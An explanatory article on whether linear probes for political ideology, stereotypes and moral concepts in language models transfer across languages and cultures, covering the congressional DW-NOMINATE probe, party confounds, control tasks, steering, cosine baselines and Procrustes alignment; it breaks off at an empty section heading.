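# Do Probes for Political and Social Concepts Transfer Across Languages and Cultures?

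## How a probe for a political or social concept is built

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers use probes to study what a model represents internally rather than what it writes. They have built probes for grammar, geography and sentiment, and more recently for political ideology, social stereotypes and moral concepts. Some propose using political probes to audit whether a chatbot's answers lean left or right. Most of these probes rely on English text and categories from the United States, but people use the models in many languages and ask them about the politics of many countries. Whether a probe built on American material gives meaningful readings elsewhere depends largely on how researchers built it.

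### Activations, heads and linear probes

Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model from Meta, is typical of the models studied. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. The model has 32 layers, and each in turn adds something to the vector. Part of what a layer adds comes from its 32 attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. When the model reaches the word "said", for example, a head can bring in information about the person named a few words earlier. Each head produces a vector of 128 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the accumulated vector into probabilities for the next token. The intermediate vectors, whether from one head or a whole layer, are called activations.

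To build a probe, a researcher needs a set of texts and a label for each, meaning an outside measure of the concept, such as a politician's ideology score. The researcher runs every text through the language model, records an activation, and fits a second, much smaller model that predicts the label from the activation. The language model stays fixed throughout. In a linear probe the prediction is a weighted sum:

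ŷᵢ = θ · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activation for text i, and θ is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. Geometrically, θ is a direction in activation space. Moving an activation in that direction raises the predicted score, which doesn't change if the activation moves at right angles to θ.

With 128 weights and a few hundred labelled texts, ordinary regression would partly fit noise. Ridge regression counters this with a penalty on large weights. It picks the θ that minimises

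L(θ) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ · xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error against the true labels yᵢ. The second term grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets how heavily it counts. At λ = 0 the formula is ordinary regression, and a very large λ pushes all the weights towards zero.

A probe's good fit on its training texts proves little, so researchers use cross-validation. They split the data into parts, train the probe on all but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. For scores such as ideology, they often report a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to +1 (identical).

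### The congressional probe

Most later work on ideology builds on Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. They studied all 552 people associated with the 116th United States Congress (2019 to 2021): 449 members of the House, 102 senators and the president. They wrote one prompt for each person. It asks the model to generate a statement by the named person, "a politician in the United States", and supplies the opening of the reply, "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activation of every attention head at that point, before the model had written anything of its own. The prompt contains almost nothing besides the name, so whatever the probe picks up must come from associations the model formed with that name in training.

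They then fitted a separate ridge probe to each head, 1,024 in all for Llama-2-7b-chat, and did the same for two other open models, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. Each probe predicted a lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score, a measure of ideology that political scientists compute from recorded votes. They split the lawmakers at random into two halves, trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the two Spearman correlations. The ridge penalty had only a modest effect. Llama-2's best head scored 0.818 with no penalty and 0.854 at λ = 1, the value they adopted.

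The best single head reached 0.854 in Llama-2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna, and many heads in the middle layers came close to 0.8. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised these scores to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885.

Kim and colleagues call a concept linearly represented if linear probes predict it well and more flexible probes predict it no better. To test this, they also fitted small neural networks to the same activations. The best of these scored 0.855 in Llama-2, 0.838 in Mistral and 0.872 in Vicuna. Compared with the linear probes, this was a slight gain in one model, a slight loss in another and no real change in the third, so the concept meets their definition.

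The probes were trained only on lawmakers' names, so they might have picked up a pattern specific to lawmakers. To test this, the researchers prompted the models to report news in the name of 400 American outlets, such as Fox News and CNN, and applied the probes without retraining. They compared the predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose analysts score articles in groups of at least three, balanced between left, centre and right. The correlations were 0.798, 0.764 and 0.720, which is evidence that the direction extends beyond lawmakers. The researchers also ran the probes token by token over essays that the models wrote on immigration, abortion and similar issues. The readings turned liberal where an essay described the benefits of immigration and conservative where it described the problems. These essay results are only illustrative, and the researchers left a systematic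 evaluation to later work.

### What the label contributes

A probe trained on DW-NOMINATE scores can recover only the distinctions those scores contain. The method uses legislators' yes and no votes on bills to place them on a map. Voteview's *About the project*, from the academic project that publishes the scores, compares the result to a road map on which closeness represents similar voting records. The first dimension, which runs from −1 to +1, separates liberals from conservatives through most of American history. A second dimension captures splits within the major parties over issues such as slavery and civil rights, but the probes don't use it. Leaving it out loses little for modern Congresses. Conference slides by Kim, Evans and Schein cite an estimate that the first dimension alone explains 83% of the variation in congressional votes.

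Scores based on votes are an imperfect guide to belief. Lewis (2026), in *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates*, explains why four of the best-known left-wing Democrats in the House received middling scores in the 116th Congress. On a 2019 bill to fund the response to the border crisis, they were the only Democrats to vote against their party, and so voted with nearly every Republican. Because the scoring method doesn't account for motives, it counts a protest from the left as a conservative vote and shifts the four towards the Republicans. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez scored −0.330, 29th most liberal of the 58 first-term Democrats with a score, and Ilhan Omar scored −0.296, ranking 33rd. If a language model associated both women with the far left of their party, that association would be correct, but it would lower the probe's measured accuracy.

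The problem goes beyond four people. UChicago News' *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds* describes research by Fowler and Lewis, who argue that highly ideological members are the most likely to cast such protest votes, so standard models of voting understate the distance between the parties. Party leaders also influence how members vote, which affects the scores. For this reason, *Do the coordinates represent ideology?*, a guide to interpreting DW-NOMINATE, points to the older and more neutral term "ideal point" for what people loosely call an ideology score. Every score also comes from one legislature with two parties, so a probe can't learn from these labels to distinguish a social democrat from a green, or a Christian democrat from a market liberal.

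Labels for stereotypes and moral concepts come from human judgement instead of votes. For stereotypes, researchers typically ask crowd workers to write or rate pairs of sentences that differ only in the social group they mention, and the label indicates which version matches a common stereotype. The best-known English sets relied on workers in the United States. For moral concepts, annotators usually mark which values a text appeals to, often using the categories of moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that groups moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Both kinds of label depend on who the annotators were, which categories they were given, and what counts as a stereotype or a moral appeal where they live.

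### Ideology or party?

In a Congress where almost all Democrats vote to the left of almost all Republicans, a probe could score well by detecting only party. If the two parties are equal in size and do not overlap on the scale, a ranking that puts all Democrats before all Republicans but orders the members of each party at random has a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the true ranking. If the order within each party instead has a correlation of r with the true order, the overall correlation is 0.75 + 0.25r. Llama-2's best head scores 0.854, which implies an r of about 0.42 if the probe separates the parties perfectly. Tying all Democrats at one rank and all Republicans at another avoids the noise of random ordering and gives a correlation of 0.87, slightly above the best single linear probe in any of the three models.

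None of the robustness checks by Kim and colleagues separates ideology from party membership. The comparison with non-linear probes tests the form of the representation, and its result would be the same if the probes detected only party. The test on news outlets has the same problem, since a model that associates Fox News with Republicans and MSNBC with Democrats already has most of the information the test requires. When the researchers distorted the labels by cubing the scores, which keeps their order, the probes did nearly as well as before (0.841 to 0.860). When they instead replaced each score y with sin(10y), which scrambles the order, the best correlations fell to around 0.55. But the scrambling is incomplete. A Democrat at −0.4 gets a new label of about +0.76 and a Republican at +0.5 gets one of about −0.96, so a probe that responded only to party could still partly predict the new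 labels.

The obvious remedy is to report the correlation within each party. Two earlier studies did this for models' written answers rather than their activations. O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, had gpt-3.5-turbo place senators on an ideological scale. The scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.97 over the whole Senate and at 0.83 and 0.72 within the two parties, and O'Hagan and Schein attribute much of the overall figure to the ease of telling Democrats from Republicans. Wu, Tucker, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, had ChatGPT compare senators two at a time and obtained correlations of 0.967 overall, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. So some language models can order senators more finely than by party alone. The activations of smaller models probably contain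 some of this finer ordering too, but the published probe results do not establish how much.

In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) reproduced the figure of 0.854 for Llama-2, then replaced the prompt with one that gave the politician's name and asked the model to spell it backwards. Although the new task had nothing to do with politics, the best head still predicted DW-NOMINATE at 0.771 in Llama-2, 0.682 in Llama-3.1 and 0.692 in Qwen-2.5. These values are close to what party alone would give. Nourji concludes that part of the signal comes from what the model associates with a name, including party, and leaves analyses that control for party to future work.

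Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, concedes that DW-NOMINATE correlates strongly with party identity but argues that models combine identity, party and ideology into one shared dimension. Zhang's evidence is that the same direction also affects how a model judges bias in statements and tracks the party of politicians in photographs. Zhang may be right, but a purely partisan direction would produce much the same results, and only variation within the parties can distinguish the two explanations.

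### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Another worry is that, with enough weights or enough heads to choose from, some probe will fit almost anything. The simplest check is to shuffle the labels, so that each lawmaker receives someone else's score, and train again. When Kim and colleagues did this, the correlation fell from 0.85 to about 0.15, a drop large enough to rule out luck as the explanation for the original result. The remaining correlation is probably a selection effect, since the best of 1,024 chance results, on test halves of 276 people, should be about that high.

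Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this idea into a general method. They objected to the picture of a probe as a thermometer that simply registers what is there, and compared it to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as on materials. A control task measures the skill. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives a plain example from grammar. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs might just memorise that "walk" is a verb. So the researcher gives every distinct word a random part of speech, keeps it the same wherever the word occurs, and trains a second probe on this invented grammar. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

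selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with low selectivity could have learned nearly any set of labels, so only high selectivity suggests that the activations carry the real property. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. An analogous measure exists for numeric labels, such as ideology scores. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, shuffled the target values ten times as a control and reported how much lower the real probe's error was, as a proportion of the average control error.

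A weakness of the method is its assumption that the probe solves the random task without help from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after one of its probes scored 74.48% on the random task, only about 20 points below its score on the real one. Activations carry the identity of each word, which is all a probe needs to learn the fixed tag assigned to that word.

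The shuffled-label control has a different limitation for the congressional probe. Each lawmaker appears only once, in either the training half or the test half, so memorising names cannot help and a fully shuffled label is unlearnable by design. The control can rule out chance, but it cannot detect whether the probe uses party as a shortcut, because full shuffling removes the label's link to both party and ideology. A better control shuffles labels only within groups, such as parties. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for an unrelated problem. Its probes predict whether an internal state taken from a chain of reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another computation. Early states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore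 shuffles outcomes only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes beat it.

Applied to Congress, the same design would shuffle DW-NOMINATE scores separately among Democrats and among Republicans. A probe that detects only party would still score near 0.75. If the real probe scored higher, that would be evidence that it also detects ideological differences within parties. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Nourji report such a test.

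### Why readable does not mean used

A probe that passed all of these controls would show that the activations contain information about ideology that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the model uses this information when it writes. Later layers may ignore the direction, and much of the information associated with a name is irrelevant to the task. With the backwards-spelling prompt, for example, ideology was readable at 0.771 even though it has no conceivable role in that task.

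The gap also shows when the model's answers are less accurate than its activations would allow. *The Amplifying Mirror*, a 2026 study of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained probes to predict the party of members of Congress from their tweets. At layer 18 the probe reached an AUC of 0.945, which means that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time. When asked directly, the model named the right party for 64.4% of the tweets. AUC and accuracy are different measures, but if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.945 corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%, well above the model's 64.4%.

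To show that a model uses a direction, a researcher has to change the activation along it and see whether the output changes, which is called steering. Kim and colleagues shifted the slant of generated essays this way, but only by steering the earlier layers. In layers 22 to 32 of Llama-2, steering had no detectable effect, even though a head in layer 26 predicts ideology at 0.84. An auditor who reads "conservative" off that head therefore learns something about the model's internal state but very little about what it will write.

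### Another language or another society

Cross-lingual transfer means that a probe trained in one language works on the same content in another. Cross-cultural transfer means that a probe trained on one society's categories works on another society's politics, stereotypes or morals, whatever the language. The two are easy to confuse because a change of language usually brings a change of country. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2026) separates them for the opinions that models express. Surveys show that political opinions differ between societies, but whether a model's opinions differ between languages is a separate question. Probes can be tested for each kind of transfer separately too. For example, a probe trained on American politicians with English prompts can be tested on the same politicians with prompts in another language, or on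 another country's politicians with English prompts.

| | Prompt in English | Prompt in German |
|---|---|---|
| **US politicians** | The training setting | Cross-lingual transfer: same people, same scores, new language |
| **German politicians** | Cross-cultural transfer: new party system, same language | Both at once |

If the probe does poorly on German politicians with German prompts, a researcher cannot tell whether the change of country or the change of language caused the poor result. Separating the two requires the other two cells, which researchers have filled unevenly. Kim and colleagues' supplementary test on 411 parties from outside the United States used English prompts, so it belongs in the lower-left cell. Nourji's probes for the European Parliament also belong there, although they were trained from scratch on European scores.

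The rows also require different labels. An American senator has the same DW-NOMINATE score whether the prompt is in English or German, so a test along the top row changes only the language. Members of the Bundestag have no DW-NOMINATE score, so a test that moves down a row needs a second measure, such as expert placements of the parties or scores computed from their manifestos. A low correlation may then mean that the American direction fits German politics badly, or that the German measure captures something different from DW-NOMINATE.

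## What it means for two languages to share a representation

What a test of cross-lingual transfer can show depends on what the researcher means by a shared representation. The phrase covers four different claims.

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | The activations in each language carry the concept | Train a separate probe in each language and check it on held-out texts |
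| Zero-shot transfer | A probe trained in one language works in the other | Apply the English probe to German activations without retraining |
| Alignment | The concept has the same direction in both languages | Compute the cosine between the two directions and compare it with the cosine between two probes trained on separate samples of one language |
| Same effect | The same change to the activations has the same result | Add one direction while the model writes in each language and compare the outputs |

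Decodability is the weakest claim because each language gets its own probe. A model could keep ideology in entirely different parts of its activations in English and in German, and both probes would succeed even though the English probe would fail on German. Transfer can also be partial. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports probes that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in six languages and five models. These probes transferred between many pairs of languages, but not between every pair in every model. The analysis pools all the grammatical phenomena of a language, so it is hard to tell why a particular pair fails.

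### Shifts and rotations

A hypothetical probe trained on English gives left-wing texts an average score of −1 and right-wing texts an average score of +1. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the probe classifies a text as right-wing if it scores above 0. It misclassifies a right-wing text only when the score falls more than two standard deviations below the average, which happens 2.3% of the time. The error rate for left-wing texts is the same, so accuracy is 97.7%.

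Now suppose German activations have the same layout but sit 1.5 further along the English direction, which adds 1.5 points to every German text's score, whatever its politics. Left-wing texts then average +0.5 and right-wing texts +2.5. The probe labels almost every right-wing text correctly but only 16% of the left-wing ones, so its accuracy falls to about 58%. The shift doesn't change how the German texts rank against each other, so the AUC is still 99.8%, as in English. From the same activations, a researcher who reports accuracy would conclude that the probe barely transfers, while one who reports AUC or a Spearman correlation, as Kim and colleagues do, would conclude that it transfers perfectly.

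Centring removes the 1.5-point shift and restores the probe's 97.7% accuracy. The researcher computes the average activation for each language and subtracts it from the activation of every text in that language. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which examines how models represent the same number in different languages, centres activations before comparing directions.

Real languages seem to differ partly by an offset of this kind. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, ran the same questions through a model in English and in 19 other languages and, for each language, averaged the difference between its activations and the English ones. They then gave the model worked examples in English followed by a question in another language, and added that language's average difference to the activations of the prompt, often only to those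 of the examples. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on maths problems in 12 languages from 61.0% to 65.9%. Random vectors of the same length raised it to 62.4%, so most, but not all, of the gain depended on the vector's direction.

Centring assumes that both samples contain the same mix of left-wing and right-wing texts. If four in five of the German texts are right-wing, their average lies 0.6 above the midpoint between left and right. Subtracting that average lowers the right-wing texts to +0.4, and accuracy reaches only 83%. Centring would also erase a real difference in average ideology between two countries, so it needs care when the aim is to compare scores between countries.

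A rotation does a different kind of damage. Suppose the German texts are already centred, but the direction that separates left from right makes an angle of 60 degrees with the English one. The English probe registers only the part of the German contrast that lies along its own direction. Since cos 60° = 0.5, left-wing texts average −0.5 and right-wing texts +0.5. If the noise is equally large in every direction, accuracy is 84%, and centring cannot improve it. For an angle φ, the accuracy in this example is

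accuracy = Φ(2 cos φ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations.

| German activations | English probe | English probe after centring | AUC of English probe | Probe retrained on German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as English | 97.7% | 97.7% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Shifted by 1.5 | 57.9% | 97.7% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Rotated by 60° | 84.1% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
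| Rotated by 90° | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 97.7% |

The last column never changes, which is why decodability in both languages does not imply zero-shot transfer.

Neither of them implies the same effect, either. In the top row, German and English activations have the same layout. Suppose the later layers set the slant of the next sentence by multiplying the ideology score by a weight w, which is 1 when the model writes English and 0 when it writes German. Adding 2 to the score would then turn left-wing English into right-wing English but leave the German unchanged, and every probe test would still give a perfect result. This is plausible because the late layers of Llama-2 show something similar within English, where Kim and colleagues could read ideology from those layers but could not change the output by steering them.

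### What to compare a cosine with

The cosine between two directions θ₁ and θ₂ is

cos φ = θ₁ · θ₂ / (‖θ₁‖ ‖θ₂‖)

The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. A raw value is hard to interpret without a floor and a ceiling to compare it with.

The baseline for judging the cosine between two directions is the value that unrelated directions would give. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), a study of how models judge factual claims in several languages, points out that the cosine between two arbitrary directions in d dimensions clusters around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. That is 0.016 for a full layer of 4,096 numbers and 0.088 for a single attention head of 128 numbers, the kind of activation that the congressional probe reads. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore almost 13 standard deviations above chance in a full layer, but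 just over two in a head. Because a cosine near zero means an angle near 90 degrees, finding that angle between two directions shows little beyond what chance would produce. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, for example, the direction that separates true from false claims is at about 90 degrees to the direction the model uses to deliver its verdict, in every language including English.

Two probes trained on different English samples won't agree perfectly, because each also fits some noise. We shouldn't expect probes from two different languages to agree more closely than that. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. It uses roughly two million short stories written by language models in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German. The stories are in matched pairs that contrast a concept with its opposite, such as honesty and deception,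 and cover 1,036 concepts. A concept's direction is the average activation on its stories minus the average activation on the opposite's stories. With only eight stories on each side, the direction separated new stories well, with a median AUC between 0.81 and 0.93 depending on the model. Yet two directions computed from separate sets of eight had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 250 stories on each side, the cosine rose to about 0.99.

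So a cross-lingual cosine of 0.4 could be a sign of serious rotation or of nothing but small samples. If each estimated direction is the true one plus independent noise, a rough correction is available:

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁ r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the cosines between independently trained directions within each language. If both are 0.43, an observed cosine of 0.4 suggests a true cosine of about 0.93. If a study reports only the observed value, readers can't estimate the true cosine.

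When Scherbakov and colleagues built directions from four languages and tested them on the fifth, the median AUC was 0.997 to 0.999. The cosine with a direction built from the fifth language's own stories was 0.947 to 0.959, below the ceiling of about 0.99. That gap suggests a small but real rotation, although the ceiling was computed from stories pooled across all five languages, not from a single language. A cosine of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees. In the example above, that angle would lower accuracy by half a percentage point, so transfer can look perfect even when the directions differ.

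In the same experiments, two language models wrote the stories, and changing the model changed the directions more than changing the language did. Directions computed from one model's stories had a cosine of only 0.865 to 0.873 with those from the other's. The stories in every language started from the same one-sentence descriptions of each concept. This makes the experiments a clean test of language, but they don't show whether Russians and Spaniards would describe honesty in the same way.

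### Aligning two spaces

A low cosine has another possible cause: the model may hold everything about German, and not just ideology, in a rotated copy of the English space. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment removes such a rotation. The researcher collects sentences with their translations, puts the centred English activations in the rows of a matrix Y and the centred German ones in the same rows of a matrix X, and looks for the R that solves

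minimise ‖XR − Y‖² subject to RᵀR = I

The double bars with the square stand for the sum of all squared entries, so the formula asks for the smallest total distance between each German sentence and its English partner. The condition RᵀR = I allows R to turn or reflect the space but not to stretch it, so the distances and angles among the German texts survive. Multiplying out the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY), where tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Only the last term depends on R. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, then yields the answer:

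XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, so R = UVᵀ

A German direction θ becomes Rᵀθ in English coordinates, where it can be compared with an English direction. In the 60-degree rotation example, R rotates the German texts back, and the English probe's accuracy returns to 97.7%. Researchers have used this kind of alignment to transfer political steering directions from one language to another.

A rotation R in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, so with a few hundred sentence pairs, it would closely align even two sets of unrelated random vectors. Only the fit on pairs not used to compute R therefore counts as evidence.

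A good fit on new pairs still doesn't show that the concepts match, because for any two directions there is a rotation that maps one onto the other. Suppose a researcher pairs left-wing English texts with German texts about cities, and right-wing English texts with German texts about villages. The fitted rotation R will map the German contrast between city and village onto the English contrast between left and right, and the cosine will be close to 1 even on new pairs of the same kind.

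Translated sentences on neutral subjects such as sport or weather avoid this mistake, but R then depends on the translator's judgment of which texts are equivalent. If the pairs include political labels translated word for word, R will map one label onto the other even where they name different positions in the two countries. Alignment makes directions comparable, but comparing them still requires evidence about meaning from outside the model.

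The later layers of a model work on the activations as they are, without applying R. If a German direction matches its English counterpart only after alignment, an auditor can read it with a rotated probe but has no reason to expect the unrotated English direction to change the German output.

### A neutral space or an English one?

The best-known evidence on how models handle several languages comes from Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. They studied Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and only 0.17% German. In one task, they gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur", which it should translate as the Chinese character for flower. They tracked the computation with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's vector into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer.

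The largest version of the model has 80 layers. Up to about layer 40, no sensible word came out. From layer 41 to 70, the leading candidate was the English word "flower", although neither the question nor the answer was in English. The Chinese character became the leading candidate only in the last ten layers.

Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's middle layers work in a space of concepts, and that English words lie closer to those concepts because the model saw so much English. They argue against the idea that the model translates into English and back, because on their measure only a small part of the middle-layer vector is relevant to the next word, and the logit lens does not reveal the rest. The vocabulary may also explain some of the apparent reliance on English. All the Chinese words in the experiment were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and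 13% of the Russian words. When the task was to repeat a word, the probability of the Chinese word rose with that of the English word or before it, while the other languages still went through an English phase.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They ran the smallest Llama-2 on two translation prompts, such as "book" from German into Italian and "lemon" from French into Chinese. Then they copied the vector at the end of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time. When they copied it before layer 12, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. Between layers 12 and 16 it answered "lemon" in Italian, and from about layer 16 on it answered "book" in Italian. The output language had entered the vector before the concept did, so the two were separable to some degree.

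That result leaves two possibilities open. A model might hold "book" in a form common to all languages, or it might hold a German "book" and a Russian "book" and have a separate route from each to Chinese. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors for "book" over prompts with five different input languages and pasted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If the representations were specific to each language, the average should be a muddle. If each is a common part plus a language part,

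z(book, German) = z(book) + z(German)

then averaging leaves the common part intact. The model translated the average correctly, and did so with more confidence than it had for a vector from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain. Six other models showed the same pattern, including one trained specifically to be multilingual.

This is good evidence for a language-neutral space, at least for words like "book" and "lemon". Dumas and colleagues concede that more complex concepts might behave differently and that they did not study words tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Political concepts are surely more like these than like "book" or "lemon".

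A "neutral" representation can still contain information about language. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that probes identified which of ten languages a word came from with at least 96% accuracy at every layer of every model. In the middle layers of several model families, the directions with the most variation carried almost no information about the language, while probes could identify it from the small remaining variation with 99% accuracy. The language information was mostly separate from the main content, but a probe with enough weights could still use it.

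Several asymmetries favour the view that the shared representation is centred on English. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that grammar probes trained on English worked to a useful degree on Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, while probes trained on other languages transferred less well. It attributes this to the amount of English in the training data. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, a probe could tell true claims from false ones in every language shown, but the model's own verdicts were less accurate than the probe's, and the gap was wider outside English. Neither finding settles whether the shared space is centred on English, because a model trained on far more English may have cleaner English representations, and a probe trained on cleaner examples will transfer better even in a language-neutral space.

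The choice between the two readings matters a good deal for political concepts, though it hardly matters for simple nouns like "lemon", which means the same thing in Chinese as in English. Suppose a model learned "conservative" mainly from American text and represents German politicians in the same space. A probe trained on Congress would then transfer well to German prompts, but it would do so because of the American bias that an auditor might hope to rule out. Dumas and colleagues suggest that Western cultural biases may spread through the shared space in this way.

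### Heads that hold a concept and heads that act on it

Dumas and colleagues changed whole vectors, but a probe usually reads a small part of the model, often one attention head. The part where a concept looks the same across languages may not be the part that drives the output.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) looked for both kinds of head in four Llama and Qwen models. They used seven relations between words, such as antonym and cause–effect, and wrote prompts for each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. They identified the heads that cause the right answer by scrambling the examples in a prompt to remove the relation, copying in one head's activation from an intact prompt, and measuring how much this restored the right answer. They identified the heads that represent the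 relation independently of format by checking whether a head's activations were more alike for prompts with the same relation than for prompts with different ones.

The two searches turned up almost entirely different heads. Among the top five on each list there was no overlap in any model, and among the top 20 there were between zero and four heads in common. Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the causal heads into what the literature calls a function vector, and those of the format-independent heads into what they call a concept vector. Function vectors for the same relation were almost at right angles to each other when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. (This comparison is between formats, and says little about the angle between languages.)

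Language affected the results of steering. One prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English-to-French translation and ended with "salty". Without steering, the largest Llama model favored the French translation. Adding a function vector taken from English antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One taken from French antonym prompts instead raised the probabilities of "su" and "dou", apparently the beginnings of French words for sweet. The concept vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when it came from English prompts and by 54 when it came from French ones, so it represented the idea of an antonym with less dependence on language. However, adding it had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation.

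Kim and colleagues chose their heads by predictive accuracy, a criterion closer to the search for format-independent heads than to the search for causal ones. For ideology, the two kinds of heads must overlap somewhat, because steering through the chosen heads shifted the slant of English essays. Still, a head that gives the same ideology reading in English and German might contribute nothing to the model's answers in either language.

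The largest recent test of whether the same intervention works in several languages is *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers computed directions for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. For each direction, they took the average activation for figurative examples and subtracted the average for plain image captions in the same language. They then added a direction from one language while a model continued a plain caption in another, and used a separate model to check whether the result contained the intended figure of speech.

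Across 408 combinations of model, figure of speech and language pair, the share of outputs with the intended figure rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. The share rose by a statistically significant amount in 233 combinations and fell by a significant amount in six. The average gain was 17.2 percentage points for metaphor but only 1.0 for sarcasm.

To find out what the languages had in common, Liu and colleagues averaged the directions from all but one language and used the average to steer the model in the language left out. In 15 of 24 combinations of model and language, the average worked at least as well as the language's own direction. When they removed the shared part from a language's own direction, steering became weaker in all 24. So for figurative speech, the part of the direction that languages share accounts for most of the steering effect.

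It is unclear how specific that part is. In a check on English and Chinese, averages built from other figures of speech also raised the rate of the intended one, so some of what transfers may be a general push away from the flat style of captions. A political direction could have the same flaw. If its left-wing examples are mostly activist speeches and its right-wing examples are mostly business reports, steering would change the register in every language, and a judge could mistake this for a change in ideology.

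### Languages with little training data

Most of this evidence comes from languages with plenty of text online. Where text is scarce, it is easier to see that two languages can share a representation more in one sense than in another. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) compares English with twelve languages in a Gemma model, using several measures. One of them, SVCCA, indicates how well the main dimensions of two sets of activations can be matched. It ranged only from 0.62 for Quechua to 0.69 for several others, so by this measure all twelve languages share about the same amount with English. But a probe for entity type did much better in some languages than in others.

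The study also found the direction that separates African from Western content in each language, and measured its angle to the same direction in English. The angle generally widened in the middle layers and narrowed again towards the output. This does not fit well with the simple view that representations of different languages are most alike in the middle layers. For Amharic, the direction was still noticeably rotated from the English one at the last layer. The African languages did not form a separate group from the comparison languages, which included Finnish and Quechua, so the study does not support the idea of a single gap between African languages and the rest.

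Kirtane and Huang's results suggest that a simple offset helps more in some languages than in others. On the maths problems, adding the Swahili offset raised accuracy from 56.0% to 65.5%, almost the 66.7% that the model reached with worked examples in Swahili. In Basque, the offset raised accuracy from 32.1% to 36.9%, less than a quarter of the way to the 52.4% reached with Basque examples. If political probes behave similarly, centring might nearly solve the problem in one language but leave most of it in another.

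The experiments on figurative speech show that a language can be a good source of directions but a poor target for them. In Qwen3-8B, directions computed from Bengali raised the rate of figurative speech in other languages by 18.9 points on average, but directions from other languages changed the rate in Bengali by only −0.6 points. German showed the reverse pattern, with gains of 6.7 points as a source and 19.4 as a target. So the model had a usable representation of Bengali figures of speech, even though directions from other languages had almost no effect when it wrote in Bengali.

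Part of the reason may be that Qwen3-8B can't write the figure of speech very well in Bengali. When Liu and colleagues asked for it directly, it appeared in 20.8% of the model's Bengali outputs, compared with 61.1% for Ministral, where steering towards Bengali did work. Anyone steering political opinions in a language with little training data would do well to run the same check first, by asking the model directly for a left-wing and a right-wing text.

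## What "left" and "right" mean in different political systems

The terms "left" and "right" date from 1789, when supporters of the king sat to the right of the chair in the French National Assembly and his opponents sat to the left. Politicians and voters now use them in much of the world. *The limits of ideological globalization* notes that most citizens of developed democracies place themselves on a left–right scale, which is why it has been called "political Esperanto". But the terms can mean different things to different people. A probe trained on members of Congress will give sensible readings in Poland or India only if political disagreements there resemble those between Democrats and Republicans.

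### A label, a bundle and a dimension

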